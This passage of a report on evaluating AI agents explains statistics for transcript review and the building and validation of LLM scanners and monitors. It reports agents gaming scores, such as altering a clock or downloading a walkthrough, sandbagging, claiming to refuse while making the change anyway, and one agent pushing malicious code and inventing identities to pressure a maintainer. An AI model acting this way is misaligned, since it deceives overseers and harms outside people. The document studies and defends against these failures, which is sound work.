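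Stratified sampling keeps most of the advantage and still produces a rate. The reviewer divides the transcripts into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the total. Suppose the reader takes 100 of the short successes and 100 of the other transcripts, and finds four problems in the first sample and none in the second. The raw rate is 4 in 200, or 2%, which is twenty times too high. The weighted rate is

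(0.02 × 4%) + (0.98 × 0%) = 0.08%

or about 80 bad transcripts. Put another way, each short success in the sample stands for 20 transcripts, and each of the others stands for 980. This particular sample missed the 20 problems outside the short successes, but if the reader repeated the exercise many times, the average of the weighted rates would be the true 0.1%. That is what it means for an estimate to be unbiased.

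The weighted rate tells the reader little about the worst case. The second sample was clean, but by the rule of three, 100 clean transcripts are compatible with a prevalence of up to 3%, and 3% of 98,000 is 2,940 transcripts. A purely random sample of 200, if clean, would have limited the total to 1,500. A reader who wants to find problems should therefore divide the same 100 hours differently from one who wants to show that there are few.

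For ordinary averages, cleverer sampling helps only modestly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers an evaluator who has a model's ratings of every item and pays people to check some of them. Checking a larger share of items where the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%. That saving came in a case where the model's ratings predicted human ratings very well in one group and very poorly in the other. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested several such schemes on data that already had the full set of human judgements. It recommends starting by grouping items by automatic score, sampling each group in proportion to its size and taking the weighted average. Uneven sampling sometimes did much better, but it did worse when the automatic scores were confident about a group in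 which human judgements varied a lot. In transcript review, this could happen if a scanner wrongly rated a group of transcripts as fine with high confidence.

Some safety researchers already use weights. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security study of 31,132 add-on packages for AI agents, oversampled packages that contained scripts, which were only 11.5% of the total. It also took half its sample from each of two online marketplaces, although one had 64.4% of the packages. Each package from the larger marketplace therefore counted as 1.29 packages in the final rates, and each from the smaller one as 0.71.

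### What a clean red-team result is worth

Kaur asks how much a clean red-team result should change a reviewer's mind, and defines the result's "evidential ceiling" as the largest such change possible for a given testing budget.

Suppose the reviewer is unsure whether a model gives harmful replies to 1% of the test prompts, which would be too many, or to 0.5%, which would be acceptable. A clean result is slightly more likely if the true rate is 0.5%, so it shifts the odds towards that answer. Each clean prompt shifts them by about half a percent. To cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a fraction τ (tau) of what they were, the number of clean prompts needed is roughly

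n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p × (1 − r))

where p is the rate that would be too high and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of p, here one half. At p = 1%, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts, and cutting them to a tenth takes 458. A related standard is that a model with a 1% rate should have less than a 5% chance of passing with no failures. That takes 299 prompts, which is the rule of three again with less rounding. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for all three.

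The worse a mistake would be, the larger the shift in odds a reviewer should demand. A reviewer who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, needs those odds to fall to 1 to 100. That requires 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, and 9,204 if it would fail on 0.1%.

The number of prompts needed grows as harms get rarer, and eventually no practical test is large enough. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 prompts. Even a test that large cannot halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for harms that rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

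The boundary depends on the maximum number of prompts, and a developer that could run a million would lower it tenfold. But the maximum is much smaller when people have to read the results. A reviewer with time for 300 transcripts cannot halve the odds for any harm rarer than about 1 in 200.

Clean results are still useful evidence. At a 1% rate of harmful replies, 520 clean prompts are 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful reply, because several harmful replies should have turned up. One harmful reply is stronger evidence than the clean result only when the rate is below about 0.13%.

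A failed red-team campaign is strong evidence of safety only if such campaigns fail much more often against safe models than against unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure against a new model cuts the odds that it is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. If a more forceful campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failures in a row are weaker evidence than the single failure above, because each failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Red teams usually report the attack success rate, but a high rate does not by itself show that a method can distinguish unsafe models from safe ones.

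These percentages are illustrative, and measuring them for a real method is difficult. A developer can estimate the 90% by running the campaign against a reference model known to have the problem. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The 10% is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. A campaign also counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because an attacker who adapts each prompt to the last reply is not making independent attempts. Counting all 100 prompts in such a campaign as separate trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

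### From the tests to real use

These calculations apply only to the population the sample came from. Three thousand clean transcripts of hacking exercises support a conclusion about further exercises of the same kind, but not about an agent that manages a company's payroll. The calculations do not rule out a model that behaves perfectly in every kind of situation tested and badly in every other kind.

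Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user requests to chatbots. On one measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary use, however, and real attackers might write prompts much more like the benchmarks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks that would show whether they do.

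Reading also catches only the problems that show up in a transcript. In Khurdi's experiments, one family of models made the change that needed approval while declaring that it had refused. A reader who trusted that declaration would have marked the run as clean, but the database comparison showed that the change had been made.

Evaluation awareness further weakens the link between a sample and real use. Suppose that in 120 of 300 clean transcripts the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it. At best, the other 180 give an upper bound of 1.7% for situations the model takes to be real, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which 180 those are. Tests can also overstate problems, since OpenAI's models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

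More testing may not fix this. Kaur argues that if a model settles on one way of behaving whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that one choice and together reveal no more than the choice does. In the earlier formula, ρ is then close to 1 across the whole evaluation, and a thousand clean transcripts provide little more evidence than one.

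## Which review tasks software can do

Software can go through every transcript, which removes the uncertainty that comes from sampling, but a reviewer who relies on it still needs to know whether its answers are right. Some answers take a minute to check, and others take as long as the reading they were meant to replace. The table sorts review tasks into four tiers by how easy the answers are to check, with the easiest at the top.

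| Tier | Typical question | How a person checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checks | Are all 6,390 transcripts there? | Run the check again and read the rule it applies |
| Keyword and structural search | Which transcripts contain "I'm sorry"? | Look at the matches, then sample the rest |
| LLM scanners for a defined behaviour | Did the agent refuse the task? | Read the cited passages and label a sample independently |
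| Open-ended investigation | What went wrong in these runs? | Retrace the investigation |

In an open-ended investigation, an analysis agent chooses for itself what to look for, which makes its conclusions the most expensive to check.

### Counts and re-runs

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and always gives the same answer on the same data. The simplest is a count. In UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the full account of its hacking study, nine models each made ten attempts at 71 exercises. AISI should therefore have 9 × 71 × 10 = 6,390 transcripts, and it does. A count would immediately reveal a missing folder of results.

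In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of samples, but their database holds 1,247 transcripts from four models, and 1,247 is not divisible by four. Perhaps filtering out incomplete runs removed more from some models than from others. In a real safety review, someone would have to find out which runs were missing and why.

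Re-running a scoring script is almost as simple, provided the agent could not alter the environment the script runs in. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts labelled for cheating and deliberate underperformance, includes a run in which the agent was asked to speed up a piece of code. It altered the clock instead, so that the code appeared to run a thousand times faster than it did. Re-running the scoring script in the same environment would reproduce the false score, but timing the code with an outside clock would expose it. Khurdi's database comparison is a similar check, since it does not depend on the agent's own account.

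### Machine-checked proofs

Deterministic checking goes furthest in mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI says an internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Authors must mark any gap with the word "sorry", and the public files list no such gaps in the ten main results. Nobody needs to read these proofs to know that the conclusions follow from the definitions and axioms.

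People still need to read the conclusions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the proposition in the Lean file, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. The kernel verifies only the proposition in the Lean file. A mathematician has to read that proposition and the definitions it uses, and decide whether it means the same as the published theorem. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the kernel cannot do it, because it would also accept a proof of the wrong statement.

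Differences between similar statements can be easy to miss. One of the ten results refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. OpenAI's Lean version gives an infinite family of counterexamples. Another mathematician soon independently constructed a single pair of groups that also refutes the conjecture. That pair does not confirm the infinite family, but a reader could mistake the second paper for a check on OpenAI's whole theorem.

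Judging the claimed achievement also requires knowing the literature. Reviewers of the chapter on the permanent, a matrix function similar to the determinant, accepted the proofs but had reservations about credit, because OpenAI had combined new constructions with tools that other mathematicians had already established.

The audit also shows how human review can go wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki objected to a formula in the chapter on quantum games, and their objection was sound for the formula they saw. But the software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. They withdrew the objection once the typeset page showed the bar.

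One of two reviews of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture called for major revision because some passages were too compressed to check, though neither review found an error. The Lean proof of the theorem has no gaps, so if its formal statement matches the published one, the compressed passages cast doubt only on the explanation.

After 18 reviews of the ten chapters, no confirmed error in a main result remains, though three chapters had only one review each. Sienicki and Sienicki organised and took part in the reviews, and acknowledge that they are not independent of the record they assess.

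Very little safety evidence can be written as a formal proof. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that means "the agent did nothing its user would have objected to", so a proof checker has nothing to check. Deterministic checks can cover only the parts of a review whose rules can be stated exactly.

### Keyword and structural search

A keyword search looks for particular words, and a structural search looks at the shape of a transcript, such as its length or the tools the agent called. Both take little compute, and anyone can check a match by looking at it. But a search for one phrase misses transcripts that use different wording, and the results don't show what was missed.

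UK AISI found the most serious fault in its transcripts by checking their length. About 30% of the transcripts from a model it calls B4 ran to roughly 800 messages. The researchers opened these and found that 95% of B4's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate therefore did not measure whether it could solve nearly a third of the tasks. The researchers also found from token counts that two models had barely used their reasoning mode, although it had been set to "high".

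A keyword search then measured the refusals more exactly. It found a stock apology in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5, and a warning about the provider's usage policy in 31% of B5's transcripts. (AISI's shorter summary attributes the 10% and the policy warnings to two different agents, but the full study attributes both to B5.) The search worked well because the models refused in nearly the same words every time.

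Useful signals can also come from outside the transcript. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent in a hacking test had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so evidence of it had been in the transcripts for up to three days, but nobody was monitoring them as the test ran. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

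### Building a scanner in seven steps

An LLM scanner gives a language model a transcript and a question, and records the model's answer. Dubois and colleagues divide building a scanner into seven steps and follow a single case through them.

The first step is to decide what the analysis is for. The researchers had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges where the agent must find a hidden string of characters called a flag. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust them. The analysis was therefore a quality check, so they listed the conditions that might explain a low score, including the agents' tools, token limits and instructions.

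Next, they discard empty and incomplete runs, convert the remaining records to the same format, and put them in one searchable database. Later steps depend on being able to find, for example, every failed run by one model.

The third step is to read some transcripts by hand, which Dubois and colleagues warn people are tempted to skip. In the low-scoring runs, agents had sometimes declined a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to get a rough count. The search found a few cases, but reading the results showed that models refused in many different ways, that their wording changed between generations, and that some plain refusals used none of the three terms. AISI's keyword search had worked on a model that kept repeating one sentence. A longer list would have caught more refusals in these transcripts, but nobody could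 have known how many it still missed.

Reading the transcripts let the researchers narrow their question from "can we trust these scores?" to "did agents fail because they refused?" They also listed signs of refusal. An agent can refuse directly, by saying so, or indirectly, for example by changing the subject or working on something irrelevant.

The fifth step is to design the scanner. It had to place each transcript in one of four categories:

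- the agent earnestly tried to solve the task;
- it refused in part but made meaningful progress;
- it avoided the task without openly refusing;
- it refused persistently and never attempted the task.

The scanner covered whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and then comply, and stopping at the first refusal would have misclassified such runs. The researchers tried it on ten transcripts and then ten more. Sometimes the scanning model started solving the hacking challenge itself instead of grading the attempt. To prevent this, they stated in the prompt that the model's job was to grade, and marked where the transcript began and ended.

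The sixth task is validation, which means comparing the scanner's answers with human ones. A researcher labelled 400 transcripts, and the scanner agreed on 99.0% of them across the four categories. Its F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, was 0.998 on the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all. The passage names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes these results to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them. This matters because Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again whenever the model changes.

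During validation, the researchers also found agents that abandoned a task after claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. Their definition of refusal did not explicitly include this, so they added it and reran the scanner on the same 400 transcripts. The near-perfect agreement had shown that the scanner applied the definition much as the researcher did, but checking whether the definition was complete required another look at the transcripts.

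The last step is statistical analysis of the scanner's answers. The researchers counted refusals by model. They could also have tested whether refusing predicts failure, or rerun the refused tasks with different instructions. Dubois and colleagues advise comparing any such rate with a baseline and using striking transcripts only to illustrate a finding.

### Tools for the human reader

The refusal scanner runs on Inspect Scout, an open-source program that Meridian Labs built with AISI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains how to write keyword or LLM scanners and run them on thousands of transcripts. The results appear in a viewer, where a scanner's explanation can cite the messages it relies on. A reader can go straight to a cited message instead of searching the whole transcript, and can save a judgement as a label for validating the scanner. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript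 analysis using Inspect Scout*, the ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness and calls to tools that the agent didn't have.

By default, Scout leaves out system messages when it turns a transcript into text for a custom scanner, though users can change this setting. System messages contain the operator's standing instructions, which may include the rule that the agent broke. A scanner without them could miss the violation for much the same reason that Sienicki and Sienicki misread their formula.

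Docent, from the research group Transluce, is more useful when a reader does not yet have a precise question. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* describes it as a way to find broken tasks, faults in the software around an agent, and unexpected behaviour. Dubois and colleagues credit Transluce's work on Docent with finding the benchmark whose error messages revealed that it was a test.

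UK AISI released Transect in October 2026. It helps an evaluator follow what an agent did, choose which parts to examine closely and check an interpretation against the original transcript. That check guards against automation bias when the evaluator has started from a summary.

*Hodoscope* writes a short summary of each action, leaving out details such as file names, and maps similar actions close together so that a person can look for unusual ones. Its developers argue that human judgement is still the most reliable guide to new kinds of cheating, and the tool leaves the verdict to the user. The map is a good way to notice behaviour nobody thought to define, but a poor way to find out how often it happens. Once someone has written a definition, a scanner is better for counting cases.

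### Searching for cheating

CAISI has the best-documented use of LLM scanners to check test results. It looked for agents that had obtained a solution they should not have seen or had exploited a gap in the automatic scoring. CAISI counted these cases whether or not the agent had broken an explicit rule or should have known better. The question is narrow enough for a scanner because answering it does not require working out what the agent intended.

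CAISI began with scanners that flagged too much. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes early versions that might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the rules. A false alarm takes some time to read, but staff may never notice a kind of cheating that the first version doesn't flag.

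CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a final system that gives three reviewer models the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark with examples, and a category for anything else. Each reviewer reports its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI counts a case when the average confidence is at least 5. An average of 5 can come from three moderately confident reviewers or from one that is sure and two that are doubtful. During development, disagreements between reviewers helped CAISI find unclear rules.

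The reviewers were more reliable when CAISI gave them extra information. They had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI gave them the score. They also mistook legitimate solutions to hacking challenges for cheating until CAISI supplied the intended solutions. Some false alarms came from the tests' instructions. One benchmark's instructions barred agents from using anything beyond the materials provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target program's source code. Rewriting such rules reduced the false alarms.

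CAISI reports that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of logs from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On Cybench, it found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by o3, both OpenAI models, and none by the nine other models it tested. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the flag it found there. A random sample of 100 Cybench logs would probably contain no successful cheating. CAISI responded by running its coding tests offline and limiting internet access in its cybersecurity tests to package installation and approved sites.

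Eight months later, UK AISI found far higher rates in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts, whether or not they worked, while CAISI's percentages cover only successes, and the models and tasks were different. The gap between the two agencies' figures therefore does not show that cheating has become dozens of times more common.

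AISI's scanner labels both whole runs and single actions. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. They treat its results as lower bounds because it may still miss cases. Staff still review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes any estimate of a model's capabilities, which can delay results that other people are waiting for.

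Two simpler methods did not work well. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not reliably admit to it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' reasoning was not enough either, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each step, rarely produced any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

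### What scanners find and what they miss

Scanners do well when the behaviour leaves an explicit trace. METR tested a simple LLM monitor on transcripts that people had reviewed by hand. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking (getting a good score by bypassing the task's rules) and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of clean runs during a typical evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

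Both figures probably overstate how well the monitors perform, especially on sandbagging. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it told a model to underperform and then removed mentions of the instruction from the model's reasoning. The resulting sabotage was often obvious. In one transcript, the model wrote that it should make some reasoning errors and show confusion. A model actually trying to hide its ability would have less reason to write that down.

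METR also hid the written reasoning from the monitors. This made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, but it clearly made them worse at detecting sandbagging. An agent that tampers with a scoring script leaves evidence in its code, while one that fails on purpose may leave only an ordinary wrong answer. The reward hacking comparison rests on only a few runs, but this explanation is convincing. AISI later found that models often cheat without reasoning about it, which makes the monitors' reliance on written reasoning to detect sandbagging more worrying.

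A monitor can miss cheating even when the trace shows it explicitly. In the run with the altered clock, the agent's code included a comment about shrinking the scorer's notion of time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 for cheating, and its explanation specifically ruled out tampering with timers. Someone who read only the explanation would have been wrongly reassured that the agent had left the timer alone. METR expects better prompts and stronger models to fix many such misses. Its tests date from 2025, so current models may well have a lower failure rate.

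Long transcripts are also difficult for scanners. UK AISI first gave its scanner whole transcripts, but got more reliable results with one message at a time. Language models can overlook material in the middle of a long text, and Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on scanners as an open question. METR splits transcripts into chunks and repeats the first five messages in each, so that the monitor always has the task description.

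Splitting also has a drawback, because some problems are visible only when distant messages are read together. In the invented example, no single message reveals the unauthorised use of a password. One scanner could list every password the agent used, and a second could compare that list with the instructions and the closing message. This works only if someone already suspects this kind of problem.

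AISI paid about £30, or 33 pence each, to scan 90 long transcripts message by message for one question, while a person would need 40 minutes to read 10,000 words. But the scanner read only the models' comments to the user, not their tool calls or hidden reasoning. It found that three of the older models had declared tasks unsolvable or asked for help in 20% to 60% of their messages, and that the newest models almost never did. More than three quarters of the comments from B5, one of the newest models, were empty, and the scanner had instructions to mark empty messages as clean, so part of B5's good result may reflect how little it wrote.

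Some behaviour leaves no evidence in any single transcript. When a model sandbags well, each failure looks like a genuine mistake, and the model looks less capable than it is. Detecting this would require comparing results across many tasks, for example to see whether the model fails at easy problems in one sensitive subject while solving harder ones elsewhere. METR advises against relying on transcript monitoring to catch sandbagging, even when the monitor can read the model's reasoning.

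## Measuring the errors of automated review

Suppose the invented developer runs an LLM scanner over all 100,000 transcripts. The scanner has a recall of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 transcripts that contain a problem. It has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain a problem, is therefore 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

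At 30 minutes per transcript, reading the 1,089 flagged transcripts takes about 545 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for reading all 100,000. Ten problems remain among the 98,911 unflagged transcripts.

Precision is low because the problem is rare. Sound transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the sound ones produces eleven false alarms for every real problem. The workload depends almost entirely on that rate, with each extra tenth of a percentage point adding about 100 flags and 50 hours of checking. The 5% rate that METR considered manageable would mean about 5,000 false alarms and 2,500 hours of reading. A stricter scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 70% would need only 85 hours of checking, but it would miss 30 problems instead of ten. Unlike the hours, those misses would go unnoticed unless the developer looked for them.

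### Reading the unflagged transcripts

In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to look for problems the scanner missed. Suppose they read 3,000, which takes 1,500 hours, and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 99, could still be bad. The scanner found 90 problems, so there could be 189 in all, and the test shows only that recall is at least 48%. If the readers catch 70% of problems, there could be 141 misses, and the lower bound on recall falls to 39%.

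Proving that the scanner's recall is at least 80% means showing that it missed no more than 22 problems. Reviewers would have to read about 13,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a problem, which would take 6,600 hours, twelve times as long as checking the flagged ones. The attempt would probably fail anyway, because if the scanner had missed just ten problems, a sample that large would include at least one of them about three quarters of the time.

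Showing that a scanner has high recall takes much less reading when the problem is common. If 10% of the transcripts were bad, the same scanner would miss 1,000 of 10,000 problems. A random sample of 400 unflagged transcripts would take 200 hours to read and would contain about four of the missed problems. Finding four would be enough to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 81%.

Validation sets often hide this difficulty. In their guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues recommend drawing such a set from every category of the scanner's answers, including non-detections, and keeping the human raters blind to those answers. They list the right size as an open question. If the developer checks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts and finds no problem among the unflagged ones, recall in this sample is 100%. But each unflagged transcript represents about 495 others, so a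 single miss would have lowered the estimated recall to about 15%.

Uneven sampling across categories distorts overall accuracy. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) oversampled rare categories to validate an LLM judge and reported precision and recall for each category, because overall accuracy would mostly have reflected the choice of sample.

Online platforms face a similar problem when they measure how often users see content that breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a risk score only to choose which items to examine, not to label them, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. In the running example, the developer could read more of the transcripts that the scanner almost flagged. This finds misses faster if the scanner came close to catching them, but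 it doesn't help find misses that the scanner rated as entirely harmless.

### Planted cases

A developer can avoid most of the reading of unflagged transcripts by planting known problems. It mixes, say, 100 transcripts with a known problem into the full set and counts how many the scanner flags. If the scanner flags 90, its recall on cases of that kind is between about 82% and 95%.

Planted cases may be easier than real ones, as METR's prompted examples of sandbagging probably were. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic examples when a category is rare, and name as one source *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a RAND tool that Dev, Sloan and colleagues built for testing LLM judges. But synthetic examples include only the problems their makers thought of.

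Planted cases can also mislead because of who produced them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. The same action appeared either in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier turn, and models rated it as safer or more correct in the second case. In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

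The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, and weak or absent for material from other models or people. Testing a monitor on fixed examples can therefore overstate how well it works in use. For code that GPT-5 wrote, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but ratings given in the same turn as the code were less accurate (0.89). Most transcript scanners read the record in a new conversation, so this bias should affect them less than it affects an agent that checks its own work.

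The model under review is a more realistic source of test cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies far more often, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original would give them. The method requires access to the model's weights, and an LLM judge still has to recognise the harmful replies.

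Planted cases are more useful for identifying a bad scanner than for confirming a good one. A scanner that misses obvious sabotage will probably miss subtle sabotage too, but one that catches obvious sabotage may still miss the subtle kind.

### Agreement and kappa

Developers often report how frequently a scanner agrees with human reviewers, but a scanner can have a high agreement rate and still miss every harmful case. If 4% of cases are harmful, a scanner that flags nothing agrees with a perfect human reviewer 96% of the time.

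Cohen's kappa, the two-rater form of the statistic used earlier for human reviewers, corrects for this. The useless scanner always answers "fine", so its 96% agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.

Kappa depends on prevalence. The table compares a scanner that flags nothing with the scanner from the running example, which has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate at every prevalence.

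| Prevalence | Agreement if the scanner flags nothing | Agreement of the example scanner | Kappa of the example scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.15 |
| 4% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 94.5% | 0.89 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the useless scanner has higher raw agreement. Kappa ranks the two correctly but makes the example scanner, which finds 90% of the problems, look poor. A kappa from a validation set in which half the cases are harmful therefore can't be carried over to transcripts in which almost none are. Recall and the false-positive rate describe the scanner better, as long as the cases are of a similar kind.

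The 95% agreement that Dong and colleagues report for their checklist judge is hard to interpret without knowing how common harmful answers were in the human study. Some of their agents gave the harmful answer in about 90% of tests, so a judge that flagged nothing would have scored badly on them. For an agent that rarely gives the harmful answer, a judge could reach 95% agreement by flagging nothing.

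### From flags to a rate

Sometimes the developer wants to know how common a problem is and does not need to find every case. The share of flagged transcripts is a bad estimate, since the scanner flags 1.089% when only 0.1% are bad. A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the scanner's known error rates:

prevalence = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is the share flagged, Se (sensitivity) is another name for recall, and Sp (specificity) is 1 minus the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by counting flags. If a share θ (theta) of transcripts are bad, the scanner flags a fraction Se of those and a fraction 1 − Sp of the rest:

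q = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction. In the example it works perfectly:

(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%

If the developer's validation set had put specificity at 98.5% instead of 99%, the numerator would be −0.00411 and the estimated prevalence −0.46%, or minus 464 bad transcripts. The estimate is negative because, at that specificity, false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the scanner raised. If the validation set had put specificity at 99.1%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true value. An error in recall changes the estimate much less. Putting recall at 80% instead of 90% moves it only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

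To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 sound transcripts, which would take 19,000 hours. Even then, the uncertainty in specificity would be as large as the prevalence.

The correction is much more useful for common outcomes. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model is right half the time, this judge will give it a score of 60%. The judge's raw scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. With a raw score of 30%, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that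 width is good enough for comparing accuracy scores but far too wide for estimating a prevalence of 0.1%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. Its specificity estimate comes from 94 labelled pairs, of which GPT-5.4 classified 91 correctly. The paper acknowledges that the correction assumes the model's error rates are the same across the full set.

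Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. That assumption is riskier when a developer compares two models, because the errors may also depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026) tests what happens in that case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler measures judge quality by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. J is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a low J magnifies every mistake.

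On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A safety team takes the same risk if it measures a scanner's error rates on last year's model and uses those error rates to correct results for this year's, especially if the new model describes its actions differently.

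### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference does not need the scanner's error rates. People label a small random sample, the scanner labels everything, and the two sets of labels combine as follows:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (scanner's rate in the full set − scanner's rate in the sample)

Suppose the problem is common, and people find it in 46 of 500 transcripts, or 9.2%. The scanner flags 9.0% of the same 500 but 9.9% of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly fewer problems than the full set. With λ (lambda) set to 1, the whole 0.9-point difference is added to the human rate, and the estimate rises to 10.1%. The scanner's consistent errors largely cancel because they appear in both of its rates. In the refined version, PPI++, the statistician chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ falls towards zero if the scanner's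 labels do not help. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation.

The gain depends on how strongly the scanner's labels correlate with the human ones. If 10% of transcripts were bad, the example scanner would make 500 human labels about as informative as 2,500. If only 0.1% were bad, they would be only about as informative as 540, because eleven of every twelve flags would be false. Most random samples of 500 would also contain no bad transcripts, which would make the estimate zero.

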